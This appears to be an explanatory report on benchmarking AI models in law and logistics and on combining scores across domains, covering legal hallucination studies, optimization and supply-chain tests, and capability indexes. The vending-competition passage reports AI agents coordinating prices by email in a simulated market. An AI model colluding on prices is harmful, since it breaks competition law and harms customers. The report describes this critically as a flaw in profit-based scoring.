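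In Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*, Martínez argues for comparing GPT-4 with first-time test-takers, or with people who passed if the question is how it compares with an actual lawyer. Martínez estimated that GPT-4 scored at about the 62nd percentile among first-time test-takers and the 48th among those who passed. GPT-4 passed the exam regardless of the comparison group, but a law firm would expect very different things from a model described as "better than nine out of ten test-takers" than from one described as "about average among people who passed," even though both describe the same score.

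### LegalBench

*LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023) is a large set of short legal reasoning tasks in six categories: spotting a legal issue, recalling a rule, predicting an outcome, explaining how a rule leads to an outcome, interpreting legal text, and recognizing what an argument is for.

In October 2026, Claude Fable 5 ranked first on Vals AI's *LegalBench* page with 88.56%, 1.6 points ahead of the tenth-placed model. Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scored 87.03%, so almost a year of new models raised the best score by about 1.5 points.

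Ambiguous questions may account for some of the remaining errors. One question asks where the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure describe notice requirements. The expected answer is Rule 4, which covers notice that a lawsuit has begun. A model got no credit for an answer that named Rule 5, which covers serving later documents, and mentioned Rule 4 only at the end. Vals AI acknowledges that the question only implies which kind of notice is meant.

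### Lawyers compared with AI products

Vals AI also runs studies that compare commercial legal software with practicing lawyers. The first covered seven tasks from large law firms, including summarizing documents and answering questions about them. LawSites' *Legal AI Tools Show Promise in First-of-Its-Kind Benchmark Study* (2025) reports that the AI tools matched or beat the lawyers in many cases. The lawyers did better at research in EDGAR, the US database of company filings. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025) reports that they scored 70.1% on this task, while the only product that attempted it scored 55.2%.

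The second study, Vals AI's *VLAIR*, was published in October 2025 and covered legal research. Four AI products and lawyers from one US firm answered 200 questions from large law firms, though Vals later dropped one question. The lawyers had two weeks and could use any resource except generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who had written them. Accuracy counted for 50% of the score, the quality of the cited sources for 40% and presentation for 10%. The products scored between 74% and 78%, and the lawyers scored 69%.

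The lawyers may have done better than this suggests. They wrote shorter answers, which could omit points in the reference answer that a client might not need, and they had fewer scores of zero. Some of the published figures are also inconsistent. Vals AI reports that the products beat the lawyers on 75% of the questions, by an average of 31 points, and that where the lawyers did better, they led by an average of 9 points. That implies an overall gap of about 0.75 × 31 − 0.25 × 9 = 21 points, but the reported gap is between 5 and 9 points.

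The products in the study are also a selective sample, because vendors can withdraw before publication. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private. The published scores may therefore overstate how well legal AI products perform on average.

### Place, date and disagreement

Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench*, a newer test, lets models search for cases and statutes before they answer. In one sample question, a finance company buys two refrigerated trailers and leases them to a Virginia trucking company. The trailers break down and their manufacturer goes bankrupt, so the trucking company stops paying the finance company. According to the sample answer, the trucking company must keep paying because Virginia law requires payment under this kind of lease whether or not the equipment works.

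A model gets credit for a question only if its answer includes every element on a list that lawyers wrote. The lists average about nine elements. In November 2026 the best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, passed 116 of 208 private questions (55.77%), and three others passed 115. The standard error is about 3.4 points, so the test can't rank the leaders even though they fail almost half of it. Of the three models tied for second, one cost $0.59 per question and another cost $23.06.

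LegalBench scores were a poor guide to these results.

| Model | LegalBench | Legal Research Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.56% | 49.52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.40% | 20.67% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 86.97% | 55.29% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.52% | 40.38% |

The four models score within about 2 points of each other on LegalBench but differ by up to 35 points on legal research. All-or-nothing scoring probably widens the gap, and so does having to find the law before applying it.

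The right answer to a legal question depends on where and when someone asks it. In the October 2025 study, scores were 14 points lower on questions that involved more than one jurisdiction, though there were only 14 such questions. On Legal Research Bench, models passed 28.4% of all questions but only 20.7% of those that required them to reconcile several authorities, such as conflicting court decisions. They did only slightly worse than average on questions about whether a rule was still valid, passing 27.3%. The law can also change after lawyers write the answer key, so a legal benchmark needs regular checking even if nobody leaks its questions.

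Competent lawyers often disagree about whether an answer is good enough. To choose a model judge, Vals AI had three experts grade answers and took the majority view as correct. The judge, GPT-5.4, matched the majority 87.4% of the time, while individual experts matched it 83.4% of the time on average. If each expert's own vote counted toward the majority, it is possible to work out how often all three agreed. When they were unanimous, all three matched the majority, and when they split, two of the three did. With *u* as the share of unanimous grades,

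$$u + \tfrac{2}{3}(1-u) = 0.834$$

which gives *u* ≈ 0.50. On this reading, the experts were unanimous only about half the time.

### BigLaw Bench and its successor

Harvey, a company that sells AI software to law firms, published BigLaw Bench in 2024 to test models on tasks from legal practice. Harvey's *Expanding BigLaw Bench* (2026) reports that scores rose from about 60% for models such as GPT-4o to about 90% for models such as GPT-5. Harvey also used the benchmark to check whether models tell users what they want to hear, by asking how likely certain actions were to trigger a clause in an investment agreement, first neutrally and then from each side's viewpoint. A reliable model should give the same estimate each time. With scores this high, Harvey is adding tasks from more countries and practice areas, along with research problems that current models handle badly.

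Harvey then built the harder Legal Agent Benchmark, or LAB. Because client files are confidential, its designers based fictional matters on real ones. *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes a made-up $458 million acquisition. The agent has to read the company's contracts, find clauses that a change of ownership would trigger, and write a memo for the deal team. The rubric has 57 criteria for nine issues that the designers planted in the files. Planting the issues makes grading more consistent, but the test can't show whether an agent would notice a problem that nobody had planted.

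The agent must meet every criterion to pass a task. Harvey reasons that a report that includes only eight of ten risks is materially incomplete, since a missing risk could change the terms of the deal. On Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* page in November 2026, the leader, Gemini 4 Argon, met 96.3% of the criteria but passed only 27.1% of the 120 private tasks. LAB's public tasks have about 60 criteria each. If the private ones are similar and misses were independent, a model that met 96.3% of the criteria would pass about 0.963<sup>60</sup>, or 10%, of the tasks. The actual rate is higher, probably because misses cluster in the harder tasks.

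These independent results are useful because Harvey has an interest in the test. Harvey has also trained its own model and reports that the model's pass rate on LAB's tasks is 9 percentage points higher than that of the model it started from. But the outside testers depend on Harvey's private tasks and rubrics.

### When the better-scoring memo is worse

A model can meet nearly all the criteria in a rubric and still produce something that would get a lawyer into trouble. Suppose two models each write a legal memorandum to file with a court, and the memos are graded on 20 criteria worth one point each. Memo A meets 19 (95%), but its main argument relies on a case that doesn't exist. One criterion is that the memo cites authority for each argument, and the grader doesn't look the case up. A court could sanction a lawyer who filed this memo. Memo B meets only 16 (80%), and a supervising lawyer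 would probably send it back for more work, but all its citations are real and accurate.

Subtracting points for an invented case would put memo B ahead only if the penalty were more than three points. All-or-nothing scoring would give both memos zero. Another option is to keep partial credit but give no credit to work with a serious false statement. Memo A would then score 0% and memo B 80%.

Artificial Analysis runs a version of LAB that combines this option with all-or-nothing scoring. A task scores zero if the work contains a material hallucination, meaning a false statement that would mislead a reader on a substantive point. *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* reports that Muse Spark 1.3 met 96.0% of criteria but had 1.68 material hallucinations per task and a final score of 8.9%. GPT-6.2 Astra met fewer criteria, 93.8%, but had only 0.06 material hallucinations per task and scored 15.0%.

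The choice of rule may also change rankings. Muse Wonder Full beat GPT-6.2 Astra by 7 points in Vals AI's version of LAB, which has no such check, but trailed it by 2 points in Artificial Analysis's version. The two testers also use different harnesses and judges, so the check may not explain the whole reversal.

### How often legal tools give false citations

LAB checks a model's work against the documents the model received. Legal research adds the risk that a model will invent a case or cite a real one that doesn't support the argument. As a solution, companies have advertised products that search a legal database before answering. LexisNexis, for example, promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations".

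Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested this claim with 202 questions. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support what it said. Three tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of the questions. In one example, when asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, the LexisNexis tool named a real case that another judge had decided. The answer was free of hallucination only in the company's narrow sense that the link worked.

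A tool can also lower its hallucination rate by answering less often. Ask Practical Law AI, one of the Thomson Reuters tools, gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions, and more than 40% of its complete answers contained a hallucination. The questions were deliberately difficult, and some rested on false premises, so these rates don't apply to ordinary use. The tools also date from 2024.

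Newer studies often count false citations instead of false answers. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 requests for legal documents to eight generations of ChatGPT models and looked up more than 8,000 citations. About 25% of GPT-3.5's citations were false, compared with 1.23% for the best version of GPT-4o in mid-2024 and 6.57% for GPT-5.1. The researchers counted a citation as false only if the case didn't exist or its name didn't match the reference, so the full error rates were higher.

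Even the lower rates matter in a long document. If errors are independent, the chance that a brief with 20 citations contains at least one false one is

$$1-(1-0.0123)^{20} \approx 22\%, \qquad 1-(1-0.0657)^{20} \approx 74\%$$

for the GPT-4o version and GPT-5.1. The newest model in the study is about a year old, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

Automated checking helps, but it creates extra work. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real briefs. A GPT-5 agent with search tools found 84.4% of the false citations, but the published accuracy figures imply that only about 41% of its warnings were correct. The agent found just over half of the wrong page references.

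The database used to check citations can affect the result more than the model does. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) checked the same text against two versions of a national legal registry, built ten weeks apart. The apparent hallucination rate fell from 15–21% to 0.1–1.1%. The first version evidently lacked many real authorities, so citations to them were counted as invented.

### Court cases without a denominator

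False citations also reach real courts. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker with 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, including orders by judges. Of these matters, 1,264 are from 2026. In October 2026, a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal claims from a Westlaw AI tool without checking them. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) notes that prominent firms also made such mistakes in filings from April 2026.

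These cases show that professional checking sometimes fails, but they don't establish an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI. If there were 100,000 such filings in 2026, the tracker's 1,264 matters would be about 1.3% of them, and if there were 10 million, about 0.013%. The count is also incomplete, because a false citation enters the tracker only if somebody notices it and the matter becomes public.

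For the same reason, a rising count doesn't show that models are getting worse. In October 2025 Vals AI put the number of reported cases at over 370. Since then more lawyers may have started using AI, and judges and opposing lawyers may have become better at spotting its mistakes.

### Law students with an AI assistant

Courts also need help with checking because their staff can have little time for each case. When a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit, the court can issue a default judgment, which usually means the plaintiff wins. Staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles receive up to 30,000 requests for such judgments in debt cases each year and have about four minutes for each. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) audited 188 cases that the court had approved and found that 4% had defects serious enough that the court should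 have refused the judgment.

The researchers built an assistant that checks each legal requirement and highlights the evidence in the case file. In a randomized trial with 66 law students, those who used it were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster on the average requirement. On requirements that took a lot of searching, the assistant cut errors by up to 62% and time by up to 34%.

The students had more time than court staff, which may have made the assistant look less useful than it would be in court, though experienced staff might need less help. The same team built the assistant, wrote the guidelines for the answer key and ran the trial. The answers in the key were the majority view of three trained research assistants, who sometimes disagreed despite having detailed guidelines. Pairs of them agreed in 92% of cases on whether the evidence supported the amount of the debt, but the published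 statistics imply that chance alone would have produced about 84% agreement.

Worledge and colleagues also describe two earlier experiments. In one, 59 law students with access to GPT-4 finished drafting assignments much faster, with little or no change in quality. In the other, 206 students reviewed legal complaints. AI highlighting cut their time by 30% without a measurable loss of quality, but AI summaries alone made them neither faster nor better. A summary may save little time if the reader still has to find the passages behind it.

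## What can be measured in logistics?

Logistics is the work of storing goods and getting them to the people who need them. Many of its results can be measured in dollars, hours of delay, kilometers driven or the share of days on which a product is out of stock, without a panel of experts or a model judge. Medicine has countable outcomes too, but the trials in Kenya and Sweden needed thousands of patients or years of follow-up to measure them, while a delivery company knows by evening which parcels were late.

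Some logistics problems, unlike drafting a legal memo, also have a best possible answer that a computer can find. If ten vans must visit 200 addresses, a program called a solver can search for the cheapest set of routes and sometimes prove that no cheaper one exists.

There is little research on language models in logistics. Most tests use written exercises or simulations, and the few results from real operations come mainly from the companies that ran them. General tests of professional work don't make up for this. For example, none of the four jobs in Mercor's APEX is in transport.

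### From a written problem to a mathematical model

Before a solver can help, someone has to put the problem into mathematical form. For shipments from warehouses to stores, a simple version is

$$\min \sum_{i,j} c_{ij}x_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j x_{ij} \le s_i, \quad \sum_i x_{ij} \ge d_j, \quad x_{ij} \ge 0$$

Here *x<sub>ij</sub>* is the amount sent from warehouse *i* to store *j*, *c<sub>ij</sub>* is the cost per unit, *s<sub>i</sub>* is the warehouse's stock and *d<sub>j</sub>* is the store's demand. Several benchmarks test whether a language model can turn a written description into a mathematical model like this.

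The oldest well-known benchmark, NL4Opt, has 1,101 short word problems from six fields, including transportation, according to *Not All Problems Are Best Modeled as MILP* (2026). It is close to saturation. *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, a June 2026 survey, lists a best score of 97.3% on NL4Opt, compared with 57% on IndustryOR, a set of 100 problems from industry, and 31.1% on RetailOpt-190, where many constraints apply at once.

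The survey also reports that 15% to 54% of the answer keys in such benchmarks contain errors, with the highest rate in IndustryOR. If 54 of IndustryOR's 100 keys were wrong, a flawless system would score 46%, below the best score so far. In that case, the top system must have received credit for some faulty problems, as happened on SWE-bench. The survey treats the published scores as upper limits, but wrong keys can also make scores too low, as they did on FrontierMath.

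Textbook problems also leave out much of the difficulty. *Opti-Agent-Bench* (Fu, Huang et al., 2026) contrasts a standard request to minimize shipping costs with one that a factory manager might make. The manager's processing line runs three shifts a day and can handle 500 meters of packaging film in each. Changing materials takes 45 minutes and wastes 12 meters. The manager then mentions in passing that quality inspectors can check only 200 meters per shift. This limit matters most, because the line can produce up to 1,500 meters a day but only 600 can pass inspection. A plan that ignores it will commit the factory to orders it can't deliver.

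Fu and colleagues cite an experiment with 223 written problems based on real industrial models, each with a thousand to a million variables. AI models trained specially in optimization, which had scored 80% to 95% on older tests, scored 0% to 5.5%. They had probably learned the format of the older tests, so leading general models may not show the same drop.

Newer tests try to deal with these weaknesses. *OPT-Engine* (2026) generates fresh problems of adjustable difficulty, each with an optimum that a program can verify. In *NLData2Opt* (2026), a model first has to derive or predict the numbers from data, as a planner usually does.

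### Competing with a solver

Researchers have long compared routing algorithms on standard collections of delivery problems, but those collections weren't designed for language models. *FrontierOR* (2026) includes 180 tasks from published research, covering routing, scheduling and choosing sites for facilities. The model reads a description of each problem in ordinary language and writes a program to solve it. The researchers run the program on five large cases that the model hasn't seen, with one processor core and an hour for each.

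The evaluation checks whether a logistics plan is feasible, meaning that it breaks none of the stated rules, and then compares it with the result from Gurobi, a commercial solver. The strictest score counts only feasible plans that are no more than 1% worse than Gurobi's and took no longer to find.

| Model | Feasible plan | Also within 1% of Gurobi | Also at least as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 69% | 60% | 39% |
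| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 44% | 30% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46% | 42% | 26% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 47% | 38% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34% | 29% | 22% |

Nearly all the programs ran without crashing on a small trial case. Many still failed because they left out a rule, such as a capacity limit, or gave the answer in the wrong format. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83% of the problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier but did worse here than the older GPT-5.3-Codex.

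The comparison with Gurobi is inexact because Gurobi ran out of time on 52.3% of the large cases before it could prove that its plan was the best. In half of those cases where the size of the uncertainty is known, it couldn't rule out a plan at least 24.3% better. A program within 1% of Gurobi may therefore still be far from the optimum. Fable 5 also scored higher on the 50 hardest tasks (51%) than on the full set (39%), because Gurobi is slow on hard problems and so is easier to beat.

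Models do much better when they can test and revise their programs. With 20 attempts per task, the best of three revision systems raised the score on the hardest tasks from 51% to 78%. It scored 98% on the cases it practiced on, but the 78% is more useful because a company faces new orders every day.

### When the cheaper planner costs more

FrontierOR reports feasibility and cost separately, and a buyer has to combine them. Suppose the cheapest possible plan for a day's deliveries costs $1,000. Planner A's usable plans cost 2% more than that, but 5% of its plans are unusable, perhaps because they overload a van. Planner B's plans cost 4% more and always work. Whenever a plan is unusable, the company pays for couriers and refunds, and the day costs $3,000 in total. The average costs are

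$$A: \; 0.95 \times 1{,}020 + 0.05 \times 3{,}000 = \$1{,}119, \qquad B: \; \$1{,}040$$

Planner A scores better when only usable plans are counted, but it costs $79 more per day. It would be cheaper only if fewer than about 1% of its plans were unusable.

A company can do better if a program checks each of A's plans before the vans leave and switches to B's plan when A's fails. The average cost then falls to about $1,021. This works only if the program includes all the rules. It won't catch a plan that sends a truck down a street too narrow for it unless someone has recorded the street's width.

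### The beer game with AI players

A delivery plan covers a day, but the effects of an ordering decision can last for months. The beer game, a classroom exercise from the 1960s, shows why. A retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each decide every week how much beer to order or make. Unsold stock and unfilled orders both cost money. Shipments typically take two weeks, the players can't talk to one another, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. Players often forget about beer that is already on its way and order too much. A small change in demand then causes large swings in orders at the factory, called the bullwhip effect.

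*Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) compares the costs of AI agents in all four roles with those of more than 100 students. Without special help, agents running on the small model Qwen-3 4B had costs 77% lower than the students', and agents running on GPT-5 mini had costs 33% lower. Adding shared data and a spending limit raised the best saving to 80%.

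The averages hide a lot of variation. The researchers ran the same 25-week game 30 times with each model.

| Model | Average cost | Cost of the worst run | Standard deviation, as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |

The reported savings imply that the students' average cost was between 5,900 and 6,900, so GPT-5 mini's worst run cost more than an average student game. A fair comparison would also need the students' worst games.

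Customer demand was identical in every run, so the agents caused the variation. A closer look at Qwen-3 4B showed that the variation grew from the retailer to the factory and from week to week. Having the model answer 10 or 100 times and using its most common answer didn't help, which suggests the problem was a poor ordering strategy more than random slips. The spending limit cut GPT-5 mini's average cost by 25% because it blocked panic orders after a shortage. None of these models is among today's best, so the exact figures will soon be out of date.

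*AIM-Bench* (2025) also uses the beer game and reports stock-out and turnover rates as well as costs. An agent can avoid nearly all stock-outs by filling the warehouse, so a low stock-out rate means little unless costs are low too.

### A year with a vending machine

In Vending-Bench 2, from the AI testing company Andon Labs, an agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. It orders stock, sets prices and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it. Deliveries arrive late or not at all, and customers demand refunds. The score is the agent's bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, turned $500 into just over $8,000, while Gemini 3 Pro ended with just under $5,500.

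Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 on *Vending-Bench 2*, according to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark. That is nearly eight times what Opus 4.6 made, so the test seems far from saturated, although the $63,000 was calculated rather than measured from human performance.

In another version, several agents compete at the same location. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 came first in August with an average of $11,182, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. That figure isn't comparable with the $8,000, because it depends on how well the rivals played. The agents could also email one another and began to coordinate their prices, but GPT-5.6 Sol soon sold below the minimum price it had suggested.

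Profits from price-fixing count toward the score, even though price-fixing is illegal in many countries. A bank balance is easy to measure, but it doesn't show whether a business would want to earn money that way.

### What simulations leave out

Simulations usually give an agent accurate information and a stable task, which real dispatchers often lack. A dispatcher might plan the morning's routes from yesterday's stock records and send a van to collect goods that the warehouse has already sold. Later, another van might break down, or a customer might move a delivery to the afternoon and then ask for the original time back.

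Problems such as breakdowns can change which plan is best. The plan with the lowest projected cost tends to use every van fully, so a single breakdown can delay deliveries for the rest of the day. A plan that is projected to cost 4% more but keeps a van in reserve might be cheaper over a month. It would still score worse on a test that compares plans with an optimum for fixed data.

Designers can add such events, as Andon Labs did with late deliveries and refunds. But the designers then have to decide how often a van breaks down and how an angry customer behaves, and different choices could change which model ranks first.

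### Real shops run by AI agents

Andon Labs has also put agents in charge of real businesses. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms. The agents decide what to stock, what to charge and which suppliers to use, and customers can message them with special requests. People from Andon Labs help with restocking and other physical work for a fee. The company has since opened a café, which Epoch AI says is owned and operated by an AI agent.

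Few financial results exist so far. Distill Intelligence's *Andon Labs* page, a news summary, reports that a retail agent called Mona made 44,000 Swedish kronor in sales and accepted a loss on one event for the publicity. The sales figure alone doesn't show whether the shop made a profit.

A real shop gives realistic evidence because researchers do not have to guess how customers will behave. But they cannot run the same month again with a different model. If sales rise after a change of model, the weather, a holiday or a newspaper article about the shop might be the cause. Customers may also visit because they are curious about the AI, and office workers at AI companies are not typical shoppers. Human helpers might quietly fix an agent's mistakes.

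The beer game gives a rough idea of how many runs a fair comparison would need. If a shop's results varied as much as GPT-5 mini's costs did, a 20% difference would need about 40 runs per model to reach statistical significance. At 25 weeks per run, testing each model in one shop would take about 19 years. Running many shops at once would be quicker, but they would differ in location and customers. Epoch AI expects this kind of testing to look more like repeated case studies than traditional benchmarks.

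### Robots on a production line

Physical work is easier to repeat, because a robot can do the same job hundreds of times a day. In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5, a model that controls robots using camera images and written instructions. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) describes a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. Apollo 2 humanoid robots picked loose metal brackets out of bins and placed them in containers for the line, succeeding 96% of the time.

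The 96% figure is hard to interpret. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that Google did not disclose how long the task took, how many trials there were or how fast the production line ran. If the robots succeeded in 24 of 25 trials, the true rate could plausibly be between about 80% and 99%. With 1,000 trials, the range would be about 95% to 97%. The figure's meaning also depends on what counts as a success. If it applies to single brackets and a container needs ten, only about two-thirds of the containers would be free of errors.

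The result is also specific to one task. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that the same model succeeded 93% of the time at closing a toolbox, 75% at taking down a hanging mug and 52% at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that the previous model scored 78.9% at sorting tools into kits. That test used a different robot, so the rise to 96% doesn't measure progress.

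宋 (2026), in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*, reports that Jeff Cardenas, chief executive of the robots' maker, Apptronik, said a few weeks of extra training had improved the model considerably and that its performance dropped only slightly when it moved from the laboratory to the real line. Apptronik has an obvious interest in saying so, and publishing the success rates from both settings would let others check how well the laboratory tests predicted factory performance. A factory deciding whether to buy the robots would also need to know how many correctly filled containers they produce per hour, what each one costs, and how the workers who now do the job compare.

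## Can scores from different domains be compared or combined?

Combined scores can rank models that differ a lot, but they are unreliable for identifying the best of the leading models and even less reliable for measuring the gaps between them. A point in law isn't equivalent to a point in mathematics, and every way of converting one into the other involves choices that can change which model ranks first.

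### Why plain averages mislead

Suppose model A scores 95 in mathematics and 60 in law, and model B scores 90 and 66. B has the higher average, by 78 to 77.5. But suppose that models' mathematics scores typically vary by only 2 points and their law scores by 6. A's 5-point lead in mathematics is then exceptional, while B's 6-point lead in law is ordinary. Dividing each gap by the typical spread gives

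$$\text{mathematics: } \frac{95-90}{2} = 2.5 \text{ for A}, \qquad \text{law: } \frac{66-60}{6} = 1 \text{ for B}$$

and A comes out ahead.

This correction, known as standardizing, has two problems. First, the spread depends on which other models take the tests. If several weak models joined the comparison and widened the mathematics spread to 10 points, A's lead there would shrink to 0.5 and B would come first again, although neither model had changed. Second, a narrow spread may only mean that a test is nearly saturated. With 200 questions per test, the standard error of the gap between A and B is about 2.6 points in mathematics and 4.8 in law. Divided by the original spreads, these become 1.3 and 0.8, so chance now affects the mathematics result more than the law result.

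Many published indexes are weighted averages, which need a similar conversion. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1 of the company's Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. One of the tests, AA-Briefcase, gives models an Elo rating instead of a percentage. To include it in the average, the company subtracts 500 from the rating and divides the result by 2,000. A 100-point Elo lead, which usually means winning about 64% of comparisons, counts as 5 percentage points. AA-Briefcase has a weight of 15%, so that lead adds 0.75 points to the index. HLE-Diamond, a set of difficult academic questions, has a weight of 10%, so a model would need to score 7.5 percentage points higher there for the same gain. If the company divided by 1,000 instead, the Elo lead would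 add twice as much to the index, and no fact about the models determines which divisor is right.

### Putting models and tests on one scale

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate the exchange rate between tests from the scores themselves. The team, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, gives each model a number for its capability, *C*, and each benchmark a number for its difficulty, *D*, and another for its slope, *α*. These predict the score through a logistic curve:

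$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(C-D)}}$$

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50%. Scores follow an S-shaped curve as capability increases, from close to 0% for much weaker models to close to 100% for much stronger ones. The curve is steep if the test's tasks are about equally hard, because models go from failing most of them to passing most of them over a short range of capability. A mixture of easy and hard tasks makes the curve less steep.

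On the paper's scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On a hypothetical test with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, the formula predicts scores of 23% for GPT-4 and 88% for GPT-5.

The method can also compare models that never took the same test. Suppose an old model took only test 1, a new model took only test 2, and a third model took both. Both tests have a slope of 1. On test 1, the old model scored 50% and the third model 88%, which puts the third model 2 units above the old one. On test 2, the third model scored 27% and the new model 73%, which puts the new model 2 units above the third. The new model is therefore 4 units above the old one. Based on the curve, the new model would score about 98% on test 1, and the old model would score about 5% on test 2.

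A single link like this is unreliable. If the third model had practiced for test 1, its inflated score there would make the new model look better too. Ho and colleagues therefore left out any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks. That left 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible combinations. A program adjusted the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones. Only differences between capability and difficulty affect the predictions, so the zero point and the size of a unit are arbitrary. The researchers fixed both by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

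The predictions fit fairly well for a model with so few parts. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the average *R*² was 0.81, where 1 is a perfect fit. Fitting the model takes seconds and needs no new tests.

Epoch AI now publishes a regularly updated version as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It uses a different scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The 90% intervals for leading models typically extend about 3 points to each side. Claude Fable 5, for example, scores 162.5, with an interval from 159.3 to 165.8. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are all within 1.5 points of it, so the index can't reliably rank these four.

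### Why saturated tests carry little information

The logistic curve also shows how much information a test loses as it saturates. If a model's score is *s*, a small gain in capability raises it in proportion to *s*(1 − *s*). This product is 0.25 at 50% and 0.029 at 97%, so the same gain raises a 97% score about one-ninth as much as a 50% score, and a 99% score about one twenty-fifth as much.

Sampling error also shrinks near the top, but at 97% it is still about a third of its size at 50%. A 97% score therefore measures a model's capability about a third as precisely as a 50% score on the same test. Measuring it equally precisely would take roughly nine times as many questions.

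Errors in the answer key distort capability estimates even more. Suppose 2% of the keyed answers are wrong on a test with a slope of 1. A model that should score 50% gets 49%, which lowers its estimated capability by 0.04 units. If it should score 99%, it gets about 97%, and the estimate falls by 1.1 units. The formula can allow for a lower maximum score, but only if someone knows what that maximum is.

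A 3% score on a very hard test is as uninformative as a 97% score on an easy one. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models had yet done well on them. Each test is most useful while models score in the middle, so the combined scale needs a steady supply of new tests.

If the two tests have equal slopes, model A comes out ahead of model B on the curve, because A's lead in mathematics is worth about 0.75 units and B's lead in law about 0.26. B would come out ahead only if the law test's slope were less than about a third of the mathematics test's.

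### Order without distance

Since the first reasoning models in September 2024, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without that kind of reasoning. This means that progress more than doubled in speed only if a point represents the same amount of ability everywhere on the scale, as a degree Celsius represents the same amount of warming at any temperature.

In *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, Lizka (2026) argues that equal gains on most AI benchmarks don't represent equal gains in ability. A typical benchmark is a mix of tasks, and the choice of tasks stretches some parts of the scale and squeezes others. On FrontierMath, for example, a sudden rise of 20 percentage points might reflect a broad advance in mathematics, or one new skill that solved 60 similar problems. The scores can suggest which of two models is better, but not by how much. Combining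 many tests may not help, because they share the same biases. Lizka guesses that 20 benchmarks with the same trend might provide only as much information as about three independent ones.

In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) applies the objection to the ECI. The distances on its scale come from the logistic curve the researchers chose. On a test with a slope of 1, going from 50% to 60% is a gain of 0.41 units, while going from 85% to 95% is a gain of 1.21, about three times as much. If capability rose in a straight line with the score, the two gains would be equal. Lewis notes that a straight line with cut-offs at the top and bottom fits Epoch's data about as well as the logistic curve does.

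This alone would not change the overall picture much, since ranking the models from worst to best, without regard to the distances between them, gives a result that correlates with the ECI at about 0.97. Lewis is more concerned that the tests have changed along with the models. Many of the benchmarks released from 2024 onward test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models are good at. The newer benchmarks also have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as those of earlier ones. Some of the apparent acceleration in 2024 might therefore come from the new tests. Lewis considers this evidence far from conclusive, because a real acceleration could produce the same data.

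People's impressions don't settle the question either. Ho and colleagues estimated that GPT-5 may have improved on GPT-4 by twice as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, although the later step impressed many people less. The researchers suggested that the many releases in between had made it less noticeable, or that they had too little data on the older models. Lewis thinks the estimated sizes of the steps depend mostly on the method.

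The objection matters for one of the scale's most important uses, giving early warning if AI starts to speed up its own development. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could detect a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months. Real data are harder to interpret because new tests are released along with new models.

Some useful questions can be answered using only the order of the scores. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 157.3 on the ECI in July 2026, and OpenAI's best model had passed that level in early March. The lag was therefore about four months, subject to the uncertainty in the scores, and rescaling the scores without changing their order would not affect it.

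### Time as a natural unit

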